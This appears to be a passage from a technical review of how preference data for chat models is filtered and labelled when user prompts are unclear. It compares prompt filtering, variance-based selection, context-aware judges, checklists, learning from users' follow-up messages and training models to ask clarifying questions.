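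There are two reasonable replies. Most people who use a chat model say what they want, so better answers to clear requests are valuable in themselves. The WildBench results also show no obvious damage to related tasks. The creative writing score rose from 51.8 to 56.7 and the coding score from 37.1 to 41.4, even though the filter removed many story excerpts and code prompts.

Leaving unclear prompts out may also be better than training on them badly. In the earlier example, the pair for the bare code taught the model to explain the code rather than ask what the user wanted. Dropping the pair removes that lesson but doesn't teach the model what to do instead, so the model relies on what it learned before and any habits it picks up from the clear prompts. A model trained only on clear requests may become more inclined to guess at unclear ones.

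Testing directly how filtering affects answers to unclear prompts would be fairly simple. Researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered models the same unclear prompts, taken from conversations in which the user later explained what they meant. They could then measure how often each model guessed correctly, covered several readings, or asked a useful question. Until someone does this, the benchmark results support removing these prompts to improve answers to clear requests, but provide little evidence about answers to unclear ones.

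### Variation between models

In *AIR*, He and colleagues reached a similar recommendation by a different method. For each prompt, they took five responses from different models, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them from 0 to 9, and calculated the variance of the scores. They then trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on three groups of prompts: low variance (up to 1.5), medium (above 1.5 and up to 3) and high (above 3).

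The low-variance prompts produced the best model on every benchmark, beating higher-variance prompts by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. They also beat prompts that two large language models had rated "excellent" for clarity, specificity and coherence, by 2.2 points on average. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the responses instead, low-variance prompts again did best on all but one benchmark.

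He and colleagues give a different main explanation for the result. They argue that when several models answer a prompt about equally well, the remaining differences are subtle, and learning to recognise them is more useful than learning to avoid obvious errors. They also mention unspecific prompts as one possible source of high variance, but their main argument would hold even if every prompt in the dataset were clear.

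Their measure is a poor test of clarity because the models differ greatly in ability. Average scores in the pool of 17 models ranged from 3.59 for Phi-3-mini to 7.13 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If four models score 7 on a clear but demanding question and a weak one scores 3, the variance is 2.6 or 3.2, depending on whether the formula divides by five or four. The one weak model is enough to move the question out of the low-variance group. On an obscure prompt that every model interprets the same way, the scores might be 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6, with a variance well below 1.5.

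The researchers also found that pairs with a score difference of 2 or 3 did better on average than pairs with a difference of 1 (by 1.29 points) or of 4 or more (by 5.42 points). A one-point difference may often be a scoring error, while a very large one may teach the model only to avoid an obviously bad answer. This finding is compatible with choosing low-variance prompts, because responses scored 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7 have low variance but still allow a pair with a difference of 2.

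The quality of the responses mattered more than the gap between their scores, which fits the pattern in RIP. When the researchers kept the distribution of score gaps the same, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.

When they combined their recommendations in a set of 14,000 pairs, the last step was selecting low-variance prompts, which raised the average across benchmarks from 44.61 to 45.68. Scores rose by 2.1 points on Arena-Hard and 1.2 on WildBench, but fell by 0.1 on LiveBench, whose questions have answers that a program can check. The pairs already had moderate score differences and high-quality responses by that stage, so the variance filter had less to improve.

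### Results on other data

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026), an independent comparison, reported less favourable results for RIP. It used RIP to filter 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on the prompts that remained. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 8.63%, compared with 11.90% for the same model trained on all the prompts. The win rate also fell from 39.7% to 29.7% on MT-Bench and from 33.3% to 23.9% on Evol-Instruct. A simpler filter based on reward scores lowered all three results too.

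One likely reason is that UltraFeedback contains fewer bad prompts than a raw chat log. If most prompts are already clear, strict thresholds mainly discard good data. The number of responses may also matter. Lee and colleagues generated two responses per prompt in their own method, and if they did the same for RIP, the worse of the two would be a much noisier measure than the worst of 64. So their result doesn't refute the WildChat experiment, but it shows that developers can't assume RIP will help on every dataset.

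To test how prompt quality affects responses, researchers in the same study rated 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts on qualities such as clarity and completeness, then compared the best and worst of several responses to each prompt. Better prompts raised the scores of both. This supports the first RIP hypothesis but not necessarily the second, because the gap between the scores needn't change if they rise together. In fact, Lee and colleagues argue that poor prompts weaken the contrast between responses because the model rarely produces a very good one.

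They also offer a reason why terrible rejected responses make poor training material. During DPO training, a pair has less influence as the model learns to separate the two responses. The pair's weight is σ(−*u*), where *u* is the model's implicit reward for the chosen response minus its implicit reward for the rejected one. At the start, *u* is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the rejected response is obviously bad, the model may quickly push *u* up to 3, where the weight is only about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on training. This explanation assumes that the model separates two responses faster when their scores are very different, and it applies equally to clear and unclear prompts.

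The opposite kind of filter, which discards the pairs with the smallest score differences, can also hurt performance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply on both benchmarks when the researchers discarded 90% of the pairs this way. They concluded that some harder pairs are worth keeping, though some of the fall may come from having so little data left.

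The measured gap also depends on the scorer. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a separate reward model to check the pairs in five public datasets. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. For the remaining pairs, the reward model and the original labels disagree about which response is better, so the size of the gap can't mean much. The researchers conclude that filtering by prompt quality or reward alone isn't enough. Their dataset, UltraMix, combines several signals and outperforms the best of the original datasets on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs.

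*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also describes combining signals, in this case to select prompts from live conversations with Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta prioritizes prompts that the model understands and responds to well, because these provide clearer training signals. But it also uses reward scores to measure difficulty, and keeps a mix of difficulty levels so that the model doesn't train only on easy conversations.

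### Why reinforcement learning selects for high variance

Some methods keep the prompts that RIP would remove. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models as agents on multi-step tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model attempted each task several times, and the researchers kept the tasks whose rewards varied most between attempts.

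This follows from how the training works. The model learns by comparing each attempt with the average for the same prompt:

$$A_g = R_g - \bar{R}(x)$$

*R<sub>g</sub>* is the reward for attempt *g*, and *R̄*(*x*) is the average reward over all attempts at prompt *x*. A positive *A<sub>g</sub>* makes the model more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the model succeeds in four attempts out of eight, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the values are +0.5 and −0.5. If it succeeds every time or fails every time, they are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Wang and colleagues show that the variance limits the size of the useful update:

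$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

Here *g*<sub>task</sub> is the part of the update that comes from the rewards, and *C* is a constant. Other parts of the training objective, such as the penalty for moving too far from the original model, still change the model when the variance is zero. According to the researchers, too many such prompts push the model towards generic reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the task.

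Selecting high-variance tasks raised Qwen2.5-3B's peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and its average over four kinds of task from 67.6% to 74.5%. The researchers also divided Sokoban tasks into quarters by variance and trained on one quarter at a time. Success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two highest-variance quarters, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two lowest.

Low-variance prompts don't cause the same problem in DPO. The DPO loss ignores the size of the judge's score gap, so a prompt with a narrow gap still produces a full-sized update, though its label may be wrong. RIP can therefore discard prompts with wide gaps and still leave the model enough training signal, while doing the same in this kind of reinforcement learning would remove the prompts the model learns most from.

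The source of the variance matters as much as the training method. In Sokoban, a program checks whether the model reached a fixed goal, so a high reward means that the model did what the task required. When a chat prompt is unclear, the score may depend mainly on whether the response matches the scorer's guess about what the user wanted.

Variance stops being informative when rewards depend largely on luck. *RAGEN-2* trained agents to cross a frozen lake, where they could slip in an unintended direction, and increased the randomness from 0% to 100%. Selecting high-variance tasks gave a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but none at 80–100%. Selection also needs some tasks to have much more variance than others. In one run where all the tasks had similar variance, filtering lowered the success rate by 5 points.

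Random slips on ice favour no particular action in the long run, but a reward model that prefers explanations when a prompt contains only code will prefer them almost every time. The variance from such an unclear prompt therefore pushes the model being trained strongly and consistently towards one reading, whether or not the user intended it.

The two findings are therefore compatible when RIP removes prompts whose scores depend on how the model guessed the task, and reinforcement learning keeps prompts whose rewards depend on success at a known task. They conflict over a request such as "find the bug in this code" when the model succeeds only some of the time. RIP may discard the request because the score gap is wide and the worst response is poor, but a developer who could test each answer would want to keep it. If the prompt contained only the code, someone would have to decide whether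 the user wanted a bug fixed before the answers could be tested.

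## Keeping the prompt and supplying what is missing

Removing an unclear prompt from the data also removes the user's need behind it. The alternative is to keep the prompt and add the missing information when someone judges the responses, after the user replies, or before the model answers. The table shows each approach applied to the bare code prompt, assuming the user wanted a bug fixed.

| Repair | What it adds to the bare code | Who supplies it |
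|---|---|---|
| Context for the judge | A statement such as "the user wants a repair" | A language model, by guessing |
| Checklist | Tests such as "does the response identify a fault?" | A language model, from the prompt and some sample responses |
| Follow-up message | "No, fix it" | The user, after an unsuitable answer |
| User history | A habit of asking for repairs | The user's other conversations, which a language model summarises |
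| Clarifying question | The reply "fix it" | The user, before the answer and at the cost of a turn |

### Giving the judge some context

Malaviya and colleagues tested the first repair on the 1,881 queries that three language models all marked as needing more context. The models wrote follow-up questions for each query, each with several possible answers. For a query about a five-day trip to Switzerland, the questions covered budget, preferred activities and travel companions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models rated important, about nine per query, and GPT-4o then picked a consistent set of answers.

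People who checked the contexts for 154 of the queries judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. The contexts are plausible, but the users who wrote the queries never saw them. For the bare code, GPT-4o might have to choose between "explain", "tidy" and "fix" with no evidence of what the user wanted.

The researchers compared three pairs of models in three settings. Three people judged each of 100 queries per pair in every setting, and five AI judges judged the full set. The table shows the average share of judges who gave the most common verdict, as a range across the three pairs.

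| Who saw the context | Agreement among people | Agreement among AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.0–71.3% | 64.0–73.2% |
| Judges only | 71.3–75.0% | 74.6–81.0% |
| Judges and the models answering | 74.3–76.0% | 74.5–75.9% |

Context raised agreement among the AI judges by about 3 to 11 points, and every increase was statistically significant. Agreement among people rose by about 3 to 9 points, but only the largest of the six increases was significant.

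Without context, both groups agreed little more often than chance would predict. Five judges who each flipped a coin would average 69% on this measure, and so would three people who chose at random and called a tie 10% of the time.

Context also changed which model won. The table shows the share of queries each model won in one of the pairs; the rest were ties.

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI judges: GPT-4o | AI judges: Gemini 1.5 Flash |
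|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.2% | 48.8% | 39.1% | 53.0% |
| Judges only | 40.9% | 50.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Judges and models | 52.8% | 33.0% | 68.1% | 31.8% |

The middle row is the most relevant to preference data, because the models answer the original prompt and only the judges see the added context. Giving AI judges the context reversed the winner in all three pairs, although one pair had started almost level. Giving it to human judges reversed none, and their rankings changed in two pairs only when the models also had the context and wrote different responses.

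People also called more ties once they knew what the user supposedly wanted. When they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B, ties rose from 3.75% to 17.65%, while the AI judges' ties fell below 1%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see no reason to choose when both responses fit the context, whereas AI judges check each requirement and act on small differences. In both groups, the share of written reasons that concerned style, such as tone, length and formatting, fell by 5 to 7 points.

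A developer who uses this method must decide whether to include the invented context in the training prompt. If an AI judge uses that context to label responses to bare code, but the training prompt contains only the code, the label reflects GPT-4o's guess about the context. Including the context makes the preference pair valid, but the prompt is then no longer unclear, so the model learns nothing about how to handle bare code.

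### Reward models that read a context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, apply the same idea to reward models. Their approach first settles on a context *z*, such as "the user wants a repair", and then scores the responses in that context. Let Δ be the average advantage of one response over another across everything users might mean by prompt *x*, and Δ<sub>*z*</sub> its advantage in context *z*. A hat marks the model's estimate. The model's error can't exceed the sum of two parts:

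$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat{\Delta}_z|}_{\text{misjudging the responses}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_z |\hat{\Delta}_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat{p}(z \mid x)|}_{\text{misjudging what users mean}}$$

Suppose 60% of users who paste the bare code want an explanation and 40% want a repair, and each group values the right response 3 points above the wrong one. The explanation's average advantage is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. A model that scores both responses perfectly in each context, but estimates that 90% of users want an explanation, calculates the advantage as 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. The error of 1.8 comes entirely from the wrong estimate of what users want, so reducing it requires better information about users rather than better scoring.

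To measure how well models score responses once they know the context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two responses and two contexts. Switching the context reverses which response is preferred, so a scorer without a context can only guess. For a prompt that asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context calls for nutritional and historical facts, and the other for the effect on the food industry.

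They also added contexts to 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. In the second, it also saw which response the voter had preferred. The table shows how often each scorer chose the preferred response.

| Scorer | Reversal test, no context | Reversal test, with context | Arena, no context | Arena, guessed context | Arena, context based on the vote |
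|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| The same model after training on contexts | 51.1% | 98.5% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |

The hard part with a logged prompt is finding the right context. Scorers use a context when they have one, and training makes them better at it, but on the Arena votes a guessed context improved four of the five scorers by less than 2 points. The last column is closer to an upper limit, because a context written by a model that has seen the vote can give the answer away.

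Scorers sometimes ignore the context too. When the researchers specified that the user wanted examples of bad responses, the Mistral reward model still agreed with the original Arena vote 64.8% of the time. Training on contexts lowered this to 51.8%, but ideally the model would rarely agree with the vote in this case.

A context can also describe the user instead of the prompt. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo infer a profile of each from 32 of that user's preferences. The inferred profiles raised the trained model's average accuracy from 52.8% to 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it reached with the true profiles. A profile would show what a user wants from the prompt of bare code only if that user has a consistent habit, such as nearly always wanting repairs.

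### Checklists for individual prompts

A checklist replaces one overall judgement with several yes-or-no questions about a particular prompt. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the researchers wrote checklists for 130,000 WildChat prompts by the following method:

1. Four Qwen models of different sizes answer the prompt, which gives responses of varying quality.
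2. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lists the ways a response could fail, turns them into questions and gives each a weight from 0 to 100.
3. Every checklist also gets one general requirement: the response must address the request directly and match its tone. Without this, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

To make preference pairs, the researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 72B model scored each response on each question 25 times, and a program also checked anything code can verify, such as whether a given word appears. They kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question and trained the 7B model on them with DPO.

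A checklist helped an AI judge tell a good response from a bad one on a simple translation request. Without the checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and to a string of fragments in several languages. With it, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

The table compares the trained models. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The FollowBench figure is the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint.

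| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| AI judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists did best on the two tests of detailed instructions, and the reward model did best on the two general ones. This makes sense if a checklist mainly helps a judge consider everything in the prompt.

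Such help is less useful when the prompt contains almost no information. For the prompt that is only code, the 72B model would have to invent the tests, and these would depend on how the four smaller models interpreted the prompt. If some explained the code and others repaired it, the checklist could require both. A response that did both would then win, which might suit most users, but the checklist would add no evidence about what any of them wanted.

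Checklists also take a lot of compute. Scoring the responses took about 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Taking 5 scores per question instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours but gave somewhat worse results on the harder constraints.

### Learning from the user's next message

Invented contexts and checklists both leave a language model to guess what the user meant. In a longer conversation, the user may make this clear with a reply such as "no, fix it".

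*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns these replies into preference pairs. Its method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two versions. The first uses follow-up messages in which a user retries the same task with some feedback. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct rewrites the original response based on the message, and the rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. The training prompt is the conversation before the original response, plus a short summary of the user's preferences from their other conversations.

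For the prompt that contains only code, the response that repairs the code would be chosen and the one that explains it rejected. An ordinary best-vs-worst pair might have reversed them, but here the label comes from the person who pasted the code.

The second version covers requests without feedback. The model writes 64 responses, and a reward model that also reads the user's summary picks the best and the worst. This helps with the bare code only if the summary reveals a relevant habit.

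WildChat contains ChatGPT's responses, but the researchers replaced them with Llama's to avoid training on another company's output. The user's complaint was therefore about a different response from the one in the pair. If Llama had already repaired the code, "no, fix it" would make little sense. To avoid learning from harmful follow-ups, the researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, and this may also have removed some of the mismatched pairs.

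They tested the models on the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each response with ChatGPT's original one, using a summary of the user's earlier conversations to simulate their judgement.

| Training method | Win rate against ChatGPT | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
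| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the user's history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Both kinds of user information helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on them. Rewriting responses from scratch added 13.8 points to the win rate, and using the feedback added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts are not tied to particular users, the feedback added only 0.5 points. In a small study with ten participants, people preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

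### Who gives feedback

Estimates of how often users react to a response vary widely. Peng and colleagues found that about 18% of WildChat follow-ups express an opinion of the previous answer. Jin and colleagues' figures imply about 38%, which is higher because they also count users refining their original request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. They count rephrased requests and requests for missing information, and their conversations were fairly long, averaging at least five follow-ups each. None of these figures covers people who got an unsuitable answer and left without replying.

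The users who do reply are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 people paste the bare code, 60 wanting an explanation and 40 wanting a repair, and the chatbot always explains. The 60 who wanted an explanation have no reason to complain. If the other 40 all write "fix it", every preference pair favours a repair, even though most users wanted an explanation. Follow-up messages show what a particular person wanted, but they overrepresent the readings that the original chatbot missed.

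Filtering can then remove the most informative cases. Jin and colleagues applied RIP's minimum length to the rejected response and allowed a reward gap of at most 1. The length filter removes cases where a short answer misunderstood the request, and the gap filter removes cases where the rewrite is far better because it finally does the right task. They justify the gap limit by saying that wide gaps often come from prompts with several interpretations, but the user's reply is especially valuable for these prompts.

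Some filtering was justified. Without quality filtering, rewrites with feedback raised the result on the user test by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 with it. The unfiltered data contained harmful requests, poor prompts and feedback that contradicted the original request. In one example, a user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". The experiment doesn't separate the effect of each limit, so a looser rule for unclear prompts might keep most of the benefit.

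*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses a different filter, in which Gemini 3 Flash decides whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It accepted 47.9% of the feedback. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the filter drops the message because it expresses a personal preference. It would probably also drop "no, fix it", since other people who paste the same code want it explained. The filter is sensible for correcting errors but doesn't work well for learning about unclear prompts.

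### Reward models trained on users' reactions

Peng and colleagues used users' follow-up messages to train a reward model, WildReward, instead of making preference pairs. A language model sorted the users' reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. The researchers then dropped most of the neutral reactions, which left about 186,000 responses with a score from 1 to 4.

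The reward model reads the conversation and the response, but not the user's reaction. It estimates the probability that the score *y* exceeds each level, and its reward is the expected score:

$$R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

If an explanation of the bare code has an 80% chance of scoring above 1, a 60% chance of scoring above 2 and a 10% chance of scoring above 3, its reward is 2.5. This reward reflects how satisfied users tend to be with such a response, but it doesn't show what any one of them meant. Because every response has an absolute score, a given reward also means roughly the same thing across prompts, which comparing responses to the same prompt can't ensure.

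Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which a user had objected to a justified refusal. Leaving those labels uncorrected cut the smaller model's accuracy on requests that deserve a refusal from 90.4% to 28.5% and raised its accuracy on harmless requests from 72.0% to 97.0%, because the model had become biased against refusing.

Their other correction recovered more positive examples by reclassifying a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a nearby message that had expressed satisfaction. They also treated a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of approval, which could mislabel unclear prompts. If a user pastes code without a request and the model explains it, "can you find the bug?" looks like continued interest, but the user may have wanted the bug found from the start.

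The researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct using WildReward to pick the best and worst of eight responses generated for each prompt during training. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.1% to 41.3%, compared with 37.9% with ArmoRM. When the responses were generated in advance, the win rate hardly changed. The training prompts came from a different dataset, so the result shows that users' reactions contain a useful general signal, but it doesn't show that they resolve unclear prompts.

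### Judges that don't see the feedback

Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of feedback improved answers to the short, human-written questions in MT-Bench but not to the longer ones in WildBench. Their comparisons of individual responses suggest one reason the benefit is hard to measure. They had a strong model answer LMSYS prompts twice, once using the user's negative feedback and once from scratch. A reward model given only the original prompt scored the version with feedback higher 19% of the time. When it was also given the feedback, this rose to 48%.

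Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same problem with an AI judge. On 1,000 real examples, feedback raised the share of responses that fixed what the user had complained about from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They then took the cases where only the response written with feedback fixed the complaint. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two responses without seeing the feedback, it chose the fixed one in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's.

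These figures are uncertain because another AI judge decided which responses had fixed the complaint, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, on answers in which the researchers had planted an error. On those answers, the judge that compared responses chose the fixed one in 54.6% of the larger model's cases and 80.9% of the smaller model's.

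A judge who sees only the bare code cannot know that the user later asked for a repair. A developer who collects follow-ups should therefore show them to whoever labels the pair, or a later filter may undo the correction.

### Rewarding a question by what happens next

The remaining repair is to ask the user a clarifying question before answering. Models often assume one meaning and answer immediately. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that preference labels cause this, because annotators judge each response as if the conversation ended there. Judged that way, a clarifying question is an incomplete answer, even though it may lead to a better one.

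They label pairs by simulating the next two turns. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to the clarifying question, and the model answers each of them. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies, and ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't ask needlessly.

Suppose ten people paste the bare code. Five want an explanation, three want it tidied and two want a bug found. An immediate explanation satisfies five of them. If the model first asks what they want, then satisfies everyone except one person whose bug it misses, the question scores 9 out of 10. The clarifying question is therefore the chosen response here, although it was the rejected one in the earlier best-vs-worst example.

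The researchers tested the idea on short factual questions from AmbigQA. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of expected answers a model gives with the share of its answers that are right.

| Behaviour | Model turns | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
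| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated outcomes | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, trained on simulated outcomes | 1.56–1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels from simulated outcomes worked better than labels from a reward model that judged the question alone. But always asking doubles the number of turns, and the models that could choose whether to ask lost much of the benefit.

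Those models also learned little about which questions were ambiguous. Llama 2's choices matched people's ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising when it could answer an unambiguous question correctly without help (61.9%, compared with 55.4%).

Asking for clarification also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3, a slightly larger gain than on ambiguous ones. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than resolving ambiguity. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, and their replies could have hinted at it, even though the researchers counted any reply containing the answer as a failure.

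Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a model might give several answers when a request has only a few possible meanings, but they didn't train one to do so. For the bare code, the response could briefly explain the script and point out a likely fault. The user would have more to read but wouldn't need to reply.

### When a question is worth the extra turn

In an October 2026 study, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it allows in the final result:

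$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's reply and *U*(*y*) is the value of response *y* to the user. The first term is the highest expected value of a response chosen after the user replies, and the second is the highest expected value of a response chosen without asking.

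For the ten people above, a response scores 1 if it does the task the user wanted and 0 if it doesn't. The best guess, an explanation, scores 0.5 on average. If the user's reply to a clarifying question always settles the task, the response that follows scores 1, so the question has a value of 0.5. If 95% of users wanted an explanation, the question's value would be only 0.05, which may not justify delaying everyone. The formula does not include a penalty for the extra turn, so a developer has to set one separately.

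The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to ask users about the images they wanted to generate. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user with the full description answered Qwen3-8B's questions. The training reward was the share of removed details that appeared in Qwen3-8B's final description.

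Training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the model could ask one question per missing detail. When it couldn't ask anything, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the model had learned to ask better questions instead of guessing better. When it could decide when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details.

Training with simulated users who lost patience gave no advantage, even in tests with impatient users. The researchers therefore used the model trained with patient simulated users in a study of 76 people. Each participant described a photograph and answered the model's questions for as long as they liked.

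| Average per image | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model got better results from fewer questions and in less time, though participants had to read and write more. Its images improved nearly twice as much as the original model's, but both gains were small on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. The advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions, and it wasn't statistically significant when they answered none or one.

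That pattern may not apply to the bare code. The image requests stated the task but left out many details, and each reply supplied a few of them. The bare code lacks a task, which a single reply could supply. The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted, while someone who pastes code without a question may not have decided yet.
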